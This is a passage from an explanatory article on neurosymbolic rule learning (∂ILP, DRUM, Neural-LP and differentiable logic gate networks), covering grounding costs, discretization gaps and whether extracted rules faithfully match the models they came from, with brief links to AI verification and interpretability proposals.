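# What small-scale neurosymbolic methods teach about verifiable and interpretable AI

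## Differentiable logic, its scaling record and the safety proposals it bears on

Differentiable logic is logical inference rewritten with continuous truth values and weights, so that a computer can learn if-then rules by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights that also trains neural networks. Its developers wanted a method that tolerates noisy data, as neural networks do, and produces a logic program that a person can read line by line and a machine can check. Most of the evidence that this works comes from small benchmarks. The reasons for this also matter outside the field, because several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on related kinds of readable rules or formal checks.

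### Facts, rules and forward chaining

A logic program starts from facts. One example describes a family of nine people, labelled a to i, with eight facts, including mother(i, a), father(a, b) and father(b, d). The first means that i is the mother of a. "Mother" and "father" are predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of particular objects.

Rules produce new facts from old ones. In the usual notation the arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any object at all:

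```
parent(X, Y)      ← father(X, Y)
parent(X, Y)      ← mother(X, Y)
grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
```

The last line means that X is a grandparent of Y if there is some Z such that X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y. A program can find everything that follows from the rules and facts by forward chaining. It applies every rule to every known fact, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. In the family above, the first round adds eight parent facts. The second adds seven grandparent facts, such as grandparent(i, b), which follows from parent(i, a) and parent(a, b). The third adds none, so the procedure stops. A reader can check any conclusion by tracing the two or three steps that led to it.

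In this example a person wrote the rules. In inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, a program finds them. The program receives facts about fathers and mothers, along with pairs of people labelled as grandparent and grandchild or not, and must find rules that derive every grandparent pair and none of the others. Traditional systems, which search through discrete candidate rules, are brittle because a single mislabelled example makes the intended rule fail this requirement. These systems also cannot start from an image, where it is uncertain which facts hold.

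Neurosymbolic AI is an attempt to get around this by combining neural networks with logical models to get the strengths of both. *Efficiently Learning Probabilistic Logical Models by Cheaply Ranking Mined Rules* (Feldstein, Phillips and Tsamoura, 2024) defines it in roughly this way. In some designs, people write the logic and a network only supplies the facts. The differentiable logic discussed here is more ambitious because it also learns the rules.

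### How ∂ILP learns a rule

The reference point for this work is differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), which Evans and Grefenstette developed at DeepMind and presented in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017). They tested it on tasks including the grandparent problem.

A person first supplies templates for each predicate the program will define. A template sets only how many extra variables a rule may use (Z is the extra variable in the grandparent rule) and whether the rule may refer to predicates that other rules define. Some of those predicates are invented, meaning that they are helper relations that appear in neither the facts nor the examples. The grandparent task needs one because its facts mention only fathers and mothers, and the solution has to use a relation equivalent to "parent".

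The program generates every clause, or rule, that fits the templates. Each clause has exactly two conditions, and exactly two clauses define each predicate. Even in a small worked example with one given relation and one relation to learn, the two templates generate 8 and 58 clauses, giving 464 pairs as candidate definitions.

Each pair of clauses gets a trainable weight w. A softmax function turns the weights into probabilities:

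```
probability of a pair = e^w / (sum of e^w over all pairs)
```

Raising the weight of one pair therefore lowers the share of all the others. Evans and Grefenstette first tried one weight per clause, which takes much less memory. They dropped this approach because it got stuck on the harder tasks, where the conclusions of two clauses for the same predicate overwrote each other. Using pairs explains part of the memory problem described below.

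Inference then runs as forward chaining, with numbers between 0 and 1 in place of true and false. Given facts start at 1 and everything else at 0. The program computes the "and" of two conditions by multiplying their values. For example, if parent(a, b) is 0.9 and parent(b, d) is 0.8, the grandparent rule gives grandparent(a, d) a value of 0.72. If several choices of Z could support the same conclusion, the program uses the highest product. For each pair of clauses, it keeps the larger of the two results, then averages over all pairs, weighting each by its probability. At the end of each round, the program combines the new value y with the old value x as x + y − xy, which stays between 0 and 1. The template sets the number of rounds.

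At the end, the program compares its value for an example, say grandparent(i, b), with the label, 1 or 0, and computes a penalty (cross-entropy) that grows steeply as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Every operation between the weights and the penalty is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust each weight to reduce the penalty. Training takes 6,000 of these steps. When training succeeds, one pair of clauses per predicate ends up with almost all the probability, and applying a cut-off to the probabilities turns the result back into ordinary rules.

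Using the product for "and" strongly affects how often training succeeds. Logicians have other soft versions. One takes the smaller of the two values, so no learning signal reaches the larger. Another, due to Łukasiewicz, adds the values and subtracts 1, with a floor at zero, so no signal gets through when the sum is below 1. On the grandparent task, the product version succeeded in 96.5% of runs, the minimum version in 61% and the Łukasiewicz version in none. The product has a weakness when the inputs are probabilities rather than plain ones and zeros, because a product of several of them shrinks quickly towards zero and the learning signal shrinks with it. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) starts from this problem and replaces the product with an attention-based approximation of the minimum.

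### The record on twenty small tasks

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 tasks involving arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs, with 200 runs per task from different random starting weights. A run counted as a success if its mean squared error on unseen data was below 0.0001. Eleven tasks succeeded in every run. Grandparent, list length, graph colouring and "has at least two children" succeeded in 92% to 97% of runs, "uncle" in 70%, "adjacent to a red node" in 50.5%, and one version of "even number" in 48.5%. The lowest rates were for two tasks based on the children's game Fizz-Buzz. Learning which numbers are divisible by three (Fizz) succeeded in 10% of runs, and divisibility by five (Buzz) in 14%, although the running text of the paper gives 30% for Buzz. All nine tasks below 100% had room for at least one invented predicate, and Fizz needed two.

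Evans and Grefenstette argue that a 10% success rate hardly matters, and for tasks of this size they have a point. A user can run the program many times and keep the run that fits the training data best. At 10%, 22 runs give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Choosing by training data doesn't invite overfitting here, as it does in most of machine learning, because the clauses contain only variables and no names of particular objects, so the program cannot memorise its examples. The Fizz rules were learned from the integers 0 to 6 and hold for integers of any size, whereas an ordinary neural network that the programmer Joel Grus had trained on the numbers from 100 to 1,024 failed on the numbers below 100. The argument assumes that the search space contains a correct short program and that another run takes little compute, and both assumptions weaken as problems grow.

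∂ILP also tolerated noisy data. With a tenth of the training labels wrong, its error stayed at or below 0.005 on five of six tasks. In another experiment, Evans and Grefenstette fed it the output of a network already trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it could learn "less than" from pairs of images even when they withheld 70% of the possible pairs of numbers. ∂ILP compared well with Metagol, a leading traditional system, which solved 17 of the 20 tasks within a day and fell into endless loops on the other three. But Metagol could solve some problems that ∂ILP could not, such as a chess-strategy task that needs predicates with three arguments, one more than ∂ILP allows.

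That restriction comes from the system's memory use, which Evans and Grefenstette name as its major limitation. Memory use is also why they did not try the field's larger standard datasets.

### The grounding cost

Most of these systems ground a rule before using it, which means they replace its variables with every combination of objects. The work this takes grows with the number of combinations. Grounding also produces a list of all the ground atoms, which are statements that apply a predicate to particular objects, and ∂ILP keeps a truth value for each of them.

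In the "even number" benchmark task, the list has only 265 atoms. The task's objects are the 11 integers from 0 to 10. It has two predicates with one argument ("is zero" and the target, "is even") and two with two arguments ("is the successor of" and a helper), which gives 2 × 11 + 2 × 11² = 264 atoms. The remaining atom is always false, and the program uses it as filler.

FB15K-237 is a standard test set of general knowledge drawn from the Freebase database. It has 14,541 entities and 237 relations, each with two arguments.

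| | "Even number" task | FB15K-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 11 | 14,541 |
| Predicates | 4 | 237 |
| Ground atoms | 265 | about 50 billion |
| Groundings of one rule with three variables | 1,331 | about 3 trillion |

A single list of truth values for FB15K-237 would take up 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and ∂ILP needs much more than one list. Its largest store holds three numbers for every combination of a ground atom, an object and a candidate pair of clauses. The number of ground atoms already grows with the square of the number of objects, so the store grows with the cube. In the example with 464 clause pairs and four objects, the store holds about 184,000 numbers. With forty objects, it would hold 178 million.

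Almost all of this computation is wasted, since FB15K-237 lists only some 310,000 true facts, about one for every 160,000 ground atoms. Some methods ground only the relevant combinations, which takes far less computation. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes grounding as potentially exponential and names theorem proving as the alternative, since a prover instantiates only the statements that bear on a given query. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) compares a family of selective schemes, all variants of reasoning backwards from the query. These schemes give up some of the logic's expressive power, which exhaustive grounding preserves in full but in a way that "strongly limits" scale. In the paper's experiments, the choice of grounding scheme often mattered as much as the choice of neurosymbolic method.

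### How later systems grew, and what they gave up

Reasoning backwards can still be slow. Neural theorem provers, which Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced at about the same time as ∂ILP, start from a goal and look for rules that would prove it. They represent each symbol as a learned vector so that similar symbols can partly match. In *DRUM*, Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) ran one of these provers on Kinship, a dataset with 104 people and 25 relations, and it took more than eight hours, compared with 1.2 minutes for their own system on the same machine. They could not run the prover on the larger knowledge graphs, and they left ∂ILP out of the comparison partly because of its memory use.

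DRUM itself does handle FB15K-237. Like the earlier Neural LP, it learns from a knowledge graph by treating each relation as a matrix with a 1 wherever the relation holds between two entities. Following a relation from one entity to the next is then a matrix multiplication, and the computation can keep one score per entity instead of a value for every ground atom. With 237 relations, there are over 13 million candidate rules, each a chain of up to three relations, for every relation to be predicted. DRUM learns scores for each relation at each position in the chain, so it doesn't have to evaluate the chains one by one.

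DRUM performed respectably at completing missing facts. It ranked the correct entity in its top ten in 51.6% of cases, against 54.4% for the best opaque model in the comparison. In a test on entities absent from training, DRUM scored 29%, while TransE, which depends on a learned vector for each entity, scored 0.5%. This is the best argument for learning rules, because a rule about parents also applies to people who were not in the training data.

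DRUM learns only chain rules, such as the grandparent rule, in which each condition leads to the next, from X to some Z and from Z to Y. *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning* (Yang and Song, 2019) gives an everyday example of a rule that branches instead: something is a person if it is inside a car and has clothing on it. According to Yang and Song, most differentiable rule learners of the time dealt with fewer than ten relations and a thousand entities. Their own system, NLIL, allowed branching rules and ran on a collection of annotated images with a million entities. These entities are regions in many separate images, and relations such as "inside" and "on" hold only between regions of the same image, so this is a gentler test than a million entities in one connected graph.

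Scale is hard to compare because some groups count entities and others count facts. Feldstein and colleagues put traditional rule learners at about a thousand facts and neural ones at about ten thousand. The neural figure is too low if DRUM is included, since its FB15K-237 training file holds 272,155 facts, but the order of their ranking still holds. They rank their own non-neural program highest, at a million facts. It counts recurring patterns in the data and ranks rules by a score that takes little compute. It runs on ordinary processors, and on the datasets that neural learners could also handle, it took less than 1% of their running time. The largest count of facts in this record therefore comes from a method that doesn't use gradient descent. Like the neural learners it was compared with, it accepts only predicates with one or two arguments.

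Work from 2025 and 2026 has eased some constraints. *GLIDR* (2025) argues that Neural LP, DRUM and NLIL scale only by restricting rule syntax, and it modifies their inference method to allow more general rules. Sharifi and colleagues do without templates and report tests on what they call large-scale knowledge bases. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026), a company whitepaper about a logic engine for graphics processors, demonstrates rule learning "at scale" on ship-tracking data with 3,548 labelled meetings between vessels. This is a substantial real-world dataset, but it is much smaller than those in the earlier work, which had a million facts or a million entities.

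Memory remains the obstacle in at least one neighbouring field. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) concerns rules that state what an action, such as moving a block or delivering a parcel, requires and changes. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, one of the three domains needed 16 gigabytes at 105 objects and ran out of memory at 150. The same paper also provides the best reason not to dismiss the whole approach on grounds of size. The learned rules refer to variables rather than particular objects, so they can be learned on a small instance and applied unchanged to a large one, just as the Fizz rules carry over from 6 to 1,000. This works when the problem has a small version with the same predicates and regularities as the large one. Block-stacking has such a version, but it is much less clear that open-ended human affairs do.

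### The vocabulary limit

More memory would not remove the other constraint. In the "even number" task, the template allowed one helper predicate with two arguments, and a typical successful run produced these rules, with the names adapted:

```
even(X)       ← zero(X)
even(X)       ← even(Y), plus_two(Y, X)
plus_two(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)
```

Zero is even, and a number is even if it is two above an even number. The program learned what the helper predicate means, but a person had decided to include one. Without it the task has no solution, even with more examples or longer training, because a clause with two conditions has room for only one step up from an even number, and that rule would make every number even.

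This vocabulary limit means that a system can state, learn or check only what its given predicates and rule forms can express. The rule forms also affect how reliably a system learns a concept it can express. Evans and Grefenstette repeated the same task with the same facts, changing only one line of the template so that the helper took one argument instead of two. The program then learned "odd" as the helper and defined even and odd in terms of each other. Success rose from 48.5% of runs to 100%.

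Critics of inductive logic programming have long complained that such templates supply much of the solution in advance. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the key weakness of existing systems, including their own, though they note that their templates specify less than those of other systems. Metagol needs the exact pattern of variables in each rule, and some older systems need a list of the exact predicates that may appear. As an alternative, Evans and Grefenstette had a cluster of machines try templates one after another, starting with the simplest, which removes the need for a human to supply one but takes an enormous amount of computation. The system built by Sharifi and colleagues needs less computation. It learns whether to keep, negate or drop each candidate condition, but someone must still supply the list of candidates.

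Preparing the predicates can become most of the work when ∂ILP is applied to numerical data. Wolfson and Acar (2024), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Fraud Detection*, applied it to simulated payment records. ∂ILP accepts only statements that are true or false, so they converted each numerical column, such as the amount of money, into a predicate of the form "above this threshold". They took the thresholds from a decision tree and another rule learner, so other methods had already found the informative cut points. ∂ILP then performed comparably to those methods, with no significant advantage. Wolfson and Acar see more promise in recursive rules, which a decision tree cannot express and which could, for instance, follow a chain of fraudulent transfers from one account to the next.

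The vocabulary limit may matter more for safety than the computational demands of grounding. Better hardware and selective grounding can ease those demands, but a checker with no predicate for deception cannot rule deception out, however good its logic is.

### Safety proposals with a similar hope

Some researchers want the model itself to consist of readable rules, so that inspecting the rules means inspecting the system that acts. Others would keep an ordinary neural network and extract rules from it afterwards, in the hope that the rules describe what the network does. Proposals for formal guarantees, including guaranteed safe AI, aim to prove that a whole system meets a specification, a formal statement of its requirements. A narrower approach leaves the model unexplained and uses a verifier to check each output, such as a mathematical proof or a program. People can trust the verifier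 without trusting whatever produced the output.

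## Turning soft rule weights into crisp rules

When ∂ILP finishes training, it has a probability for every candidate pair of clauses and computes each conclusion as a weighted average over all of them. A person cannot read that average as a logic program, and ordinary tools for checking logic programs cannot check it. Someone therefore has to decide which clauses to keep, and the resulting program may behave differently from the trained, weighted model. The resulting change in performance is called the discretization gap.

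### ∂ILP's cutoff

Evans and Grefenstette keep every clause whose probability is above 0.1, a value they call arbitrary. If one pair of clauses holds nearly all the probability, almost any cutoff gives the same program. The cutoff matters when the probability is spread over several pairs. For example, if one pair has a probability of 0.6, another has 0.3, and the rest share the remaining 0.1, both leading pairs pass. A conclusion that only the second pair supports has a value of 0.3 after one round of soft inference, but is true in the extracted program. If all 464 pairs in the small worked example were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.002 and the extracted program would be empty.

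Evans and Grefenstette measure how fuzzy a solution is by its entropy, where p is the probability of a pair:

```
entropy = − (sum of p × log p over all pairs)
```

Entropy is highest when all pairs are equally likely, and it falls to zero as one pair takes all the probability. On tasks with correct labels, ∂ILP reaches zero entropy unless it gets stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small adjustment improves. The entropy is zero only to within rounding, because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Evans and Grefenstette measured the success rates on the 20 tasks by running the weighted model on new data, so the rates apply to the extracted rules only because the successful models were already almost crisp.

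Wrong labels can leave the weights fuzzy, but more wrong labels don't always make them fuzzier. Evans and Grefenstette mislabelled a growing share of the training examples, and on some tasks entropy fell again as the share approached 100%. If every label in the "even number" task is wrong, ∂ILP learns a rule for odd numbers, with zero entropy. Low entropy therefore shows that the model has settled on a rule, whether or not it is the intended one.

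### Millions of soft gates

∂ILP's tasks involve only a few predicates, so they show little about what happens when a system must make millions of soft choices crisp at once. Differentiable logic gate networks provide a larger test. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced them in 2022 for fast image classification on simple hardware. Each neuron takes two inputs from the previous layer and must end up as one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates, such as "and", "or" or "pass on the first input". In the original design, the wiring is random and fixed, and training only chooses the gates. These networks have no variables or objects, so they avoid the computation that grounding requires, but like ∂ILP they learn a softmax over discrete candidates.

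During training, a neuron's output is a weighted mixture of all 16 gates:

```
output(a, b) = p1 × g1(a, b) + p2 × g2(a, b) + ... + p16 × g16(a, b)
```

The inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, the p values are the softmax of the neuron's 16 trainable weights, and each g is a smooth version of a gate. For example, "and" becomes a × b, as in ∂ILP. After training, the argmax step replaces the mixture with the gate that has the highest weight. The neurons in the last layer form one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most neurons switched on.

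Argmax can pick a poor substitute even for a single neuron. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, give the example of a neuron with a weight of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A or B":

| A | B | Soft neuron | "A" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron behaves most like "or", and rounding its four outputs gives exactly "or". Argmax compares the weights one at a time, so it picks "A", the gate with the largest single weight. However, the candidates overlap. In the second row, "B" and "A or B" both output 1, and their combined weight exceeds that of "A".

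As a remedy, Rüttgers and colleagues propose learning four numbers per neuron, one for each row of the table, and rounding each at 0.5. The rounding always gives the gate closest to the soft neuron, and the method needs a quarter of the parameters. They tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a convolutional network five times deeper than the original. After discretization, the new version was more than 1.3 times as accurate as the old one. Before discretization, the two were only a few percentage points apart, so most of the difference came from the conversion.

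### The gap on CIFAR-10

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the discretization gap as the difference in accuracy between the soft network and its argmax version. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and their standard network had 12 layers of 256,000 neurons each, or about three million gates. They reported a loss of up to about 3% from discretization. Discretizing a smaller, six-layer network lowered its test accuracy from 52.04% to 50.72%, even though both versions classified every training image correctly. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the loss was only 0.17 percentage points.

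The gap grew as Yousefi and colleagues increased the depth from six to 12 layers, and it also took longer to shrink during training. This is partly because, in a trained network of the original kind, 49.81% of the neurons still had weights spread across the possible gates about as evenly as at random initialisation. Most of these neurons were in the early layers. Argmax has little basis for choosing a gate in them, and any errors it makes there pass into every later layer.

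Their solution is to make training more like the final crisp network. At each training step, the program adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each of a neuron's 16 weights, and the neuron uses only the gate with the highest total. Gumbel noise makes each gate's chance of being chosen equal to its softmax probability. A hard choice has no useful gradient, so the program computes the gradient as if the neuron had used the soft mixture, a method called a straight-through estimator.

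Combining noise with the straight-through estimator reduced the gap by 98%, left no undecided neurons, and reached the original method's best accuracy 4.5 times faster. Noise alone narrowed the gap, and adding the estimator narrowed it further but slightly slowed learning. Yousefi and colleagues also show mathematically that the noise acts approximately as a penalty on sharp curvature in the loss. This steers training towards weights that can change a little without much effect, which helps because discretization changes the weights. Closing the gap only makes the crisp network about as good as the soft one, however, and the networks' best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was mediocre, at below 58%.

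### Why near-certain gates can still fail

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, September 2026) uses a very simple network to prove that discretization can fail even when every gate is nearly certain. Suppose the correct output is 10, and the network adds up the outputs of 1,000 neurons, each of which must become either the constant 0 or the constant 1. Training gives every neuron a weight of 99% on "0" and 1% on "1". Each soft neuron then outputs 0.01, and the total is exactly 10. Argmax turns every neuron into "0", so the crisp network outputs 0. With 100,000 neurons, each could be 99.99% certain and the result would be the same. A crisp network with ten neurons set to 1 and the rest to 0 would give the correct output, but argmax does not produce it.

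Gerlach divides the shortfall of a crisp network into three terms:

```
training gap       = loss of trained soft network − loss of best soft network
relaxation gap     = loss of best soft network    − loss of best crisp network
discretization gap = loss of argmax network       − loss of trained soft network
```

The training, relaxation and discretization gaps add up to the loss of the argmax network minus the loss of the best crisp network. The training gap is never negative. The relaxation gap is never positive, because every crisp network is also a soft network with all its weight on single gates. The discretization gap can have either sign, since rounding sometimes helps. In the example with 1,000 neurons, the training and relaxation gaps are zero, so the whole shortfall comes from discretization. But a badly trained soft network may lose nothing in the conversion and still give a crisp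 network far worse than the best one. The 98% reduction that Yousefi and colleagues achieved applies only to the discretization gap.

The theorem shows what can happen when a thousand small errors all push in the same direction. Argmax did better in Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10, where replacing a neuron in a trained convolutional network with its argmax gate typically changed the neuron's output very little. However, a gate's entropy poorly predicted how much fixing the gate would change the loss, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and architecture. An estimate based on the gradient of the loss predicted it much better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.99. But this estimate holds only for small changes, so it became unreliable when Gerlach used it to choose a gate other than the argmax one.

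The timing of the conversion had a clearer effect on accuracy. In one of the smaller networks, applying argmax at the end of training gave 64.63%, while fixing all the gates at once two-thirds of the way through gave 66.41%. Gerlach's more elaborate method of fixing them one by one gave about the same result, 66.25%.

### Policies that have to act

Errors from discretization can build up when a model chooses a sequence of actions, since one wrong move changes every situation that follows. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the learned mapping from situations to actions is known as a policy. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, train policies with one layer of soft "and" nodes followed by one layer of soft "or" nodes, and convert them into rules in four steps:

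1. Remove every connection whose removal leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged, or changes no action's probability by more than a set amount.
2. Replace each remaining weight with −6, 0 or 6, and each smooth output with a hard true or false.
3. Remove unnecessary connections again.
4. Write each remaining node as a rule.

If the policy needs to act randomly, only the "and" layer goes through the second step, and the rules carry probabilities for the actions.

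In a simple corridor task, the method produced a policy of two rules, which were to go left in state 1 and right otherwise. Performance fell on harder tasks. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.17% to 40.79%, and the policy's preferred action differed from a standard reference strategy's in 27.92% of states, up from 20.00%. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the processed policies failed to finish within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting states. In a corridor with doors, 26 of 32 training runs learned to reach the end, and 25 of those yielded working rules.

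Baugh and colleagues trace these losses to the second step, and the one failed conversion in the door corridor shows how they arise. An "or" node for one action had three conditions, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one situation, only the condition with the smallest weight held. Here is the node's total before and after the weights became 6, with the last number in each sum being the bias that makes the node act as an "or":

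```
before: 1.29 × (−0.51) + 0.76 × 0.92 + 4.33 × (−0.78) + 2.05 = −1.29  (false)
after:  6 × (−1)       + 6 × 1       + 6 × (−1)       + 12   = 6      (true)
```

The soft node had given a minor condition less weight than a major one, but a crisp "or" is true whenever any of its conditions is true. As a result, the crisp rules selected two actions at once.

When the conversion works, the rules are useful. Baugh and colleagues changed the goal of the door corridor so that the agent had to operate the goal square instead of walking onto it. They edited a few rules by hand, loaded them back into the network, and solved the new task without retraining. They also prove that the rules and the network with weights of −6, 0 and 6 always give the same truth values. The proof does not cover the network before the second step, and the losses occur during that step.

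*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, May 2026) reports much larger drops for policies written as short if-else programs. An earlier method, π-PRL, trains a weighted mixture of such programs, keeps the most probable one, and then trains it further. The table gives average rewards over three runs. DoorKey is a small grid puzzle, and the other two tasks involve simulated robots.

| Task | π-PRL, soft mixture | π-PRL, after conversion | π-PRL, after further training | DiPRL |
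|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Results varied a lot between runs, but the two robot tasks show that further training may not repair the damage. The discarded programs had contributed to the behaviour, and the remaining one was sometimes too simple to replace them. DiPRL avoids most of this by penalizing the entropy of the mixture during training and adjusting the penalty's strength automatically. Too strong a penalty makes the method commit early to a poor program. On Ant CrossMaze, DiPRL's crisp program still scored well below π-PRL's soft mixture, so crispness lowered performance even without a sudden drop.

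Hu and colleagues also prove that if the entropy is H, choosing the most probable program discards at most a share H of the probability. An entropy of 0.01 therefore means discarding at most 1%. This is consistent with Gerlach's theorem because DiPRL's entropy covers whole programs, while the theorem concerns the certainty of each gate taken separately. If 1,000 neurons each have a 99% chance of being "0", the chance that all of them are is only about 0.004%. The argmax network then has almost none of the total probability, even though each of its gates is 99% certain.

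Low entropy over whole programs is much easier to reach when there are few programs. In DiPRL's experiments, a program's depth determines its structure and the maximum depth is six, so there are at most six structures to choose between. In a network of three million gates, each with 99.99% probability on its top choice, a typical random draw would still differ from the argmax choice at about 300 gates. The bound on lost reward is also loose, because it multiplies the discarded share by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to future rewards. This factor is 100 at the common value of γ = 0.99. The bound also covers only the choice of program structure, not the separate step in which each soft condition, such as "the speed is probably above the limit", becomes a hard yes or no.

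### Equal accuracy and different answers

Most of these measurements compare averages, and two models can have the same average while giving different answers. The six-layer network on CIFAR-10 got 52.04% of test images right before discretization and 50.72% after. With those accuracies, the two versions could disagree on anywhere from about 1.3% to about 97% of the images. The upper figure is very unlikely for two versions of the same network, but the accuracies alone do not rule it out. The possible disagreement is much smaller when both models are nearly always right. On MNIST, with accuracies of 98.33% and 98.16%, the two versions can disagree on at most 3.5% of the images.

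In blackjack, the win rate fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but the share of states where the preferred action differed from the reference strategy rose by almost eight points. The preferred action must therefore have changed in at least that share of states.

Disagreements between the soft and crisp versions matter more when people use the soft one. Logic gate networks run in their crisp form, so checking the circuit checks the system in use, and any disagreement with the soft network matters only for performance. If the soft model stays in use and the rules serve to explain or certify it, the explanation or certificate is wrong wherever the two disagree.

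Even a crisp model that runs exactly as written may be impossible to read. Rüttgers and colleagues cite a circuit by Petersen and colleagues that classifies 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with just under 29 million gates. Reading one gate per second without stopping would take about eleven months. The gates are also hard to interpret. In ∂ILP's program for even numbers, a reader who knows what "zero" and "successor" mean can work out the meaning of the invented predicate. The inputs to a gate network, however, are bits that record whether a pixel's brightness exceeds some threshold, and in the original design they are wired to gates at random. Few gates are therefore likely to compute anything that people have a name for, even though each gate is exactly defined.

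## Whether extracted rules match the model they came from

Neural-LP, the system that inspired DRUM, never becomes a crisp program. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, kept its soft weights to make predictions because they treat the weights as the confidence of each rule. They also gave a procedure for extracting rules from the weights, so that people can see what the model has learned. The model still makes the predictions, so the extracted rules explain them only if the rules match the model.

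### Sound, complete and faithful rules

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, defined this agreement over every dataset the model could receive. Their rules are in Datalog, a standard language for if-then rules like those in the grandparent example. Let D be any finite set of facts, M(D) the facts the model predicts from D, and R(D) the facts the rules derive from D in one round:

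```
sound:     R(D) ⊆ M(D)   for every D
complete:  M(D) ⊆ R(D)   for every D
faithful:  R(D) = M(D)   for every D
```

Sound rules derive only what the model predicts, complete rules derive everything it predicts, and faithful rules do both. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that suggests diagnoses. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts flu for Alice. A rule that derives every disease her symptoms can indicate is unsound because it also derives tuberculosis, which the model did not predict. An incomplete set of rules may derive no diagnosis for her, which leaves the model's prediction unexplained.

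The definitions cover every D, so tests on sample data can show that rules are unfaithful but cannot prove that they are faithful. The definitions also do not require the predictions to be true, so perfectly faithful rules can reproduce a model's errors.

### How Neural-LP and DRUM score a rule

Both systems follow a chain of relations by multiplying matrices. They start with a list that has a 1 for Alice and a 0 for every other entity. Multiplying the list by the matrix for "contact" puts a 1 next to each of Alice's contacts. Multiplying the result by the matrix for "diagnose" gives the number of her contacts who have each disease. In general, as Sadeghian and colleagues note, the product counts the paths from one entity to another along the chain.

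The model has to learn which relations belong in the chain. At each step it therefore uses a weighted mixture of all the relation matrices. Multiplying out the mixtures gives a term for every possible chain:

```
score of a rule = product of the weights along its chain
score of a fact = sum over all rules of (score of the rule × number of matches)
```

A match is one way of assigning entities to the variables between the two ends of the chain. Neural-LP allows shorter chains by using extra weights that let each step use the result of any earlier one. DRUM instead adds an identity relation, which links every entity to itself, so a step that uses it stays at the same entity.

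A model with only one set of weights per step learns spurious rules. Suppose it should learn that an aunt is the sister of a parent or the wife of an uncle. It gives "sister" and "wife" a weight of 0.5 each at one step, and "parent" and "uncle" 0.5 each at the other. Both correct rules then score 0.25, but so does "wife of a parent", which makes many mothers the aunts of their own children. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that such mixing is unavoidable with one set of weights. DRUM adds up several sub-models, each with its own weights, so each correct rule can have its own sub-model.

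The procedure extracts rules by scoring every chain and keeping those above a cutoff. Yang and colleagues used the scores of facts only to rank possible answers. Tena Cucala and colleagues turned the ranking into yes-or-no predictions by adding a threshold that a fact's score must exceed. This let them compare the model with its rules.

### Why counting breaks the match

A DRUM model's score for a fact depends on how many times each rule matches. An ordinary Datalog rule applies if its conditions match at least once, and further matches make no difference. Wang and colleagues show the consequence with a model that has a prediction threshold of 1.5 and a single rule with a score of 1:

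```
diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y)
```

| Alice's contacts with flu | Model's score | Model predicts flu | Rules extracted with a cutoff below 1 | Rules extracted with a cutoff of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No flu | No flu |
| 1 | 1 | No | Flu | No flu |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Flu | No flu |

A low cutoff extracts a rule that applies too easily, after one contact, and a high cutoff extracts nothing. Neither column matches the model.

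No ordinary Datalog program matches this model, so a better extraction procedure would not help. Suppose a program derives flu for Alice when Bob and Carol both have it and both have been in contact with her. If we replace Carol's name with Bob's in all the facts, every rule that applied before still applies, because two variables in a rule may stand for the same person. The program therefore also derives flu for Alice from contact with Bob alone, where the model predicts nothing. This argument holds as long as no rule mentions Carol by name. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved the result for Neural-LP in this way, and Wang and colleagues extended it to DRUM.

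Soundness is easier to achieve. If the extraction cutoff is at least as high as the prediction threshold, a single match of any extracted rule is enough for the model to make the same prediction. But these rules miss every fact that passes the threshold only because a rule matches repeatedly or several weak rules combine.

### How much the extracted rules miss

Tena Cucala and colleagues measured the loss by counting how many of the model's predictions on the test data the extracted rules could derive. They used 12 benchmarks for completing knowledge graphs, four each from FB15K-237, NELL-995 (facts that a program gathered from the web) and WN18RR (relations between English word senses). They trained Neural-LP with chains of up to three relations and extracted rules with the cutoff equal to the prediction threshold, which gives the largest set certain to be sound.

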